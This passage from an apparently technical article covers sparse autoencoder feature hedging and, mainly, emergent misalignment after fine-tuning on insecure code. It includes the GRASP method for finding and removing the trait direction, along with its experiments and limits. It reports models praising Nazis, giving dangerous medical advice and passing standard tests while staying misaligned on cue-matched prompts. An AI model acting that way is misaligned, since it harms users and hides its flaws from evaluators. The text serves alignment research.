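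On Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it never reached zero, even with 65,536. In one case, a single added latent came to represent links to CSS style sheets in web pages. The existing latent whose component in the new latent's direction shrank the most represented "rel", an HTML attribute often used in such links.

A wider SAE has less hedging but more feature absorption. For example, a latent for American cities might not respond to New York because a more specific latent already covers it. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by requiring each nested group of latents to reconstruct the activations on its own. But the smallest groups are in effect narrow SAEs, so hedging gets worse.

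As a remedy, Chanin and colleagues propose adjusting how much each group's error counts in training. Hedging adds specific features to the general latent's encoder and absorption subtracts them, so the two effects can cancel out. In a synthetic example with one general feature and three equally common specific ones, giving the inner group a weight of 0.25 produced nearly correct latents. When the specific features had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all three.

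On Gemma-2-2b, giving each group 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved several measures compared with both standard and Matryoshka SAEs. One exception was a test of how well removing a few latents corrects the bias of a classifier trained on confounded data, where profession and gender always go together. Scores on this test were better with higher weights on the smaller groups, which the researchers could not fully explain.

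A limit on the number of active latents, like a limit on width, can cause an SAE to blend features. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with only five active latents on synthetic data with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct feature directions. They prove that the correct solution is not even a local minimum under such a limit, so training moves away from it. A lower reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity can therefore be a sign of worse latents.

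A larger synthetic test suggests that the activations themselves still separate the features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 known features and trained SAEs with 4,096 latents. The best SAE's latents detected individual features with an average F1 score of about 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Linear classifiers trained with labels reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. Stronger correlations improved the SAEs' reconstructions but slightly lowered their F1 scores.

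### Insecure code as confounded data

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller data set. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models such as GPT-4o on programming requests answered with insecure code. The users had not asked for vulnerabilities, and the answers did not mention them. The models then showed what is known as emergent misalignment: they behaved badly on unrelated topics, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice (recounted in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026).

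Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, use confounding to explain why fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it malicious in general. The training data were generated under instructions to include hidden vulnerabilities, as if a malicious programmer had written the code. This intention is a common cause of both the task (writing insecure code) and a trait (the malicious persona). Every example has both, so the data don't determine whether the model should learn to write insecure code or to be malicious in general.

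The fine-tuning data fill a single cell of the grid. Neither the task nor the trait varies, so their mutual information within the set is zero. The task and trait become dependent only when these data are combined with the model's earlier training data, which contain much ordinary code written without malicious intent. Pooling the robot data sets confounded them in the same way.

To test the role of intention, Betley and colleagues trained control models on the same insecure answers but changed the users' messages to ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. These models did not become broadly misaligned, although *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that they still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original data.

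Dubiński and colleagues later found that the control had not removed the effect completely. A GPT-4.1 model trained on the educational data gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions were worded like requests for teaching material. For GPT-4o, the figure was 0.3%. This complicates the explanation of Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, who suggest that the model learns an educator's persona from the educational data.

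A model can also link the trait to an incidental cue. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

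### Finding the trait without labels

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues propose a method, GRASP, that looks for the unwanted trait in the changes that fine-tuning makes to the model's weights. It uses LoRA, a common technique that leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small update for each of many weight matrices. The analysis treats each update as a sum of gradients, one per training example, and splits each gradient into a part for the trait and a part for the task. It makes three assumptions:

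1. The trait is coherent. Its part of the gradient has the same pattern in every example and differs only in strength. In the main version, this pattern has one input direction and one output direction.
2. The task is complex. Its average gradient is spread fairly evenly over r patterns, such as different kinds of vulnerability.
3. The spurious link surprises the pretrained model. The trait's average strength, a, is much greater than m, the size of the task's average gradient, and than the random variation left after averaging over the examples.

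Under these assumptions, the strongest pattern in the update is close to that of the trait. If the overlap between the two patterns is 1 when they are identical, then

overlap ≥ 1 − 2m / (a√r) − an error that shrinks as 1/√N,

where N is the number of examples. The proof bounds the strength of the strongest pattern, per example, from both sides. Leaving out the random error, it is at least a − m/√r, because the trait's own pattern is that strong even if the task works against it. It is also at most a × overlap + m/√r. Both bounds can hold only if the overlap is large.

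For example, if the trait is five times as strong as the task and the task has 25 patterns, the overlap is at least 0.92 with enough data. If the trait and task are equally strong and the task has only four patterns, the lower bound is zero and therefore uninformative.

GRASP then works in three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.
2. Find the strongest pattern in each weight update.
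3. Discard the updates and fine-tune again from the pretrained model, removing the component along this pattern from every gradient.

The third stage prevents fine-tuning from strengthening the trait but doesn't delete what the pretrained model already represents along that pattern. Under the assumptions, it also removes at most a fraction on the order of 1/√r of the task's average gradient.

### Three experiments

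The first experiment used the insecure-code data and a 32-billion-parameter programming model. The table compares GRASP with two versions of concept ablation, an earlier method by Casademunt and colleagues that removes labelled directions from the activations during fine-tuning. It also includes a version of GRASP that finds the direction from labelled answers. The last column shows the share of new programming tasks on which the model wrote vulnerable code. A higher value is better because writing insecure code is the task. The original model scored 39.9%.

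| Method | Labels | Misaligned, coherent answers only | Misaligned, all answers | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | none | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| Concept ablation, principal components | yes | 0.5% | not reported | 84.8% |
| Concept ablation, SAE | yes | 2.4% | not reported | 87.3% |
| GRASP with a labelled direction, two epochs | yes | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, three epochs | none | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

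GRASP removed the measured misalignment with little effect on the task. The gap between 4.0% and 59.1% for ordinary fine-tuning means that most answers counted as misaligned were also incoherent.

In the second experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned from 7,049 conversations containing bad medical advice. GRASP reduced coherent misaligned answers on general questions from 2.7% to 0.5%. On medical questions, the model followed the style of the training data as closely as after ordinary fine-tuning, scoring 2.28 out of 5 in both cases. Ablating the direction from the activations during fine-tuning left more misalignment (1.3%) but gave a higher task score (2.85).

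The third data set came from Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of which were politically right-leaning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's score for right-leaning answers on unrelated political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, while with GRASP it rose to 0.397. The substance of the model's financial advice scored 0.77 out of 5 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 with GRASP, but it had scored 1.69 before any fine-tuning, so training on these posts made the advice worse with either method. The experiment shows that GRASP limits political drift, but not that it preserves a useful skill learned from confounded data.

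### Where the assumptions could fail

The strongest pattern may not be the unwanted trait. If the task is simple, such as always answering in French, the pattern may represent the task itself. It could also represent the length or format of the answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost immediately, but that the apparent reversal was largely due to differences in response length. The method can find a pattern without labels, but someone still has to inspect it and judge whether it is worth removing, as Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend.

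A pretrained model may already have learned a spurious link, such as an association between a profession and one gender. Fine-tuning on data with the same association then produces only small gradients for that link. The theorem gives no guarantee in this case, although the resulting bias could still matter.

The evidence for a single direction is also limited. In the medical experiment, the strongest pattern accounted for 60% of the variance in the updates and was on average 2.3 times as strong as the next. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which models misaligned by different data sets shared a direction. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that this does not hold in general. In one model, the directions learned from bad medical advice and from insecure code were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of −0.04. Removing the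 insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the medical direction lowered it to 1.3%. GRASP avoids this problem because it finds a new direction for each data set, but the result weakens the case for a single malicious persona behind all emergent misalignment.

The tests may also have missed some of the remaining misalignment. GRASP's score of 0% on insecure code comes from eight general questions, each repeated 100 times. Dubiński and colleagues showed that models can pass these questions and still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembles the training data. For example, after training on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversations, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when it had to format them as Python strings.

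### Does broad pretraining make confounded data safer?

A pretrained model has probably seen insecure code without malicious intent, and malice without code. It might therefore keep the two apart even if the fine-tuning data do not. The original grid shows how this could work. Suppose that a linear classifier scores pictures as

w₁ × colour + w₂ × shape,

where a positive score means "square". Pretraining has given it the weights (0, 2), so it uses only shape. Fine-tuning on red circles at (−1, −1) and blue squares at (+1, +1) always changes both weights by the same amount, which gives (k, 2 + k). For a red square at (−1, +1), the score is −k + 2 + k = 2, which is correct for any k. A classifier trained from zero has the weights (k, k) and gives the red square a score of 0, so it cannot decide.

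Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, prove a general version of this result for logistic regression. The fine-tuning data determine the classifier's behaviour in the directions in which those data vary, and the starting weights determine it in all other directions. Pretraining can therefore help with missing combinations. But if the fine-tuning data also contain a few red squares and blue circles, the data vary in both directions, and fine-tuning leads to the same weights from any starting point, however strongly colour and shape are correlated.

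Experiments with image classifiers were consistent with this. Pretraining made models more robust to upside-down images and to tints that they had not seen during fine-tuning, but it gave almost no benefit when the fine-tuning data linked tints to particular classes and the test data did not. Pretraining can still reduce the amount of data needed to correct such a bias. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on 64 balanced photographs gave a more robust classifier of hair colour than fine-tuning it on all of CelebA.

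Results for language models are less clear. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found that pretrained models were more accurate than one trained from random weights on examples that broke the spurious correlations, but not consistently across data sets. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) found that image models can carry biases from pretraining into a new task, although adjusting the correlation in the fine-tuning data almost halved one such bias.

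Broad pretraining does not always prevent poor generalisation. The π0 robot policy followed the camera viewpoint despite its pretrained vision-language network. The models that showed emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on insecure code had been pretrained on far more varied text. The linear result does not rule out such failures, because fine-tuning a deep network also changes its internal features, which can affect answers on many topics.

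What a model learned in pretraining also affects how far the misalignment spreads. Li and colleagues measured how close test prompts were to the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to the data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards.

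Pretraining may be necessary for this kind of failure. A model trained from scratch on a few thousand pieces of insecure code could not give harmful medical advice, because it would know nothing about medicine. Since it would be safer only because it was less capable, a fairer comparison would use two models with similar abilities, only one of which had seen insecure code and malicious intent separately during pretraining.
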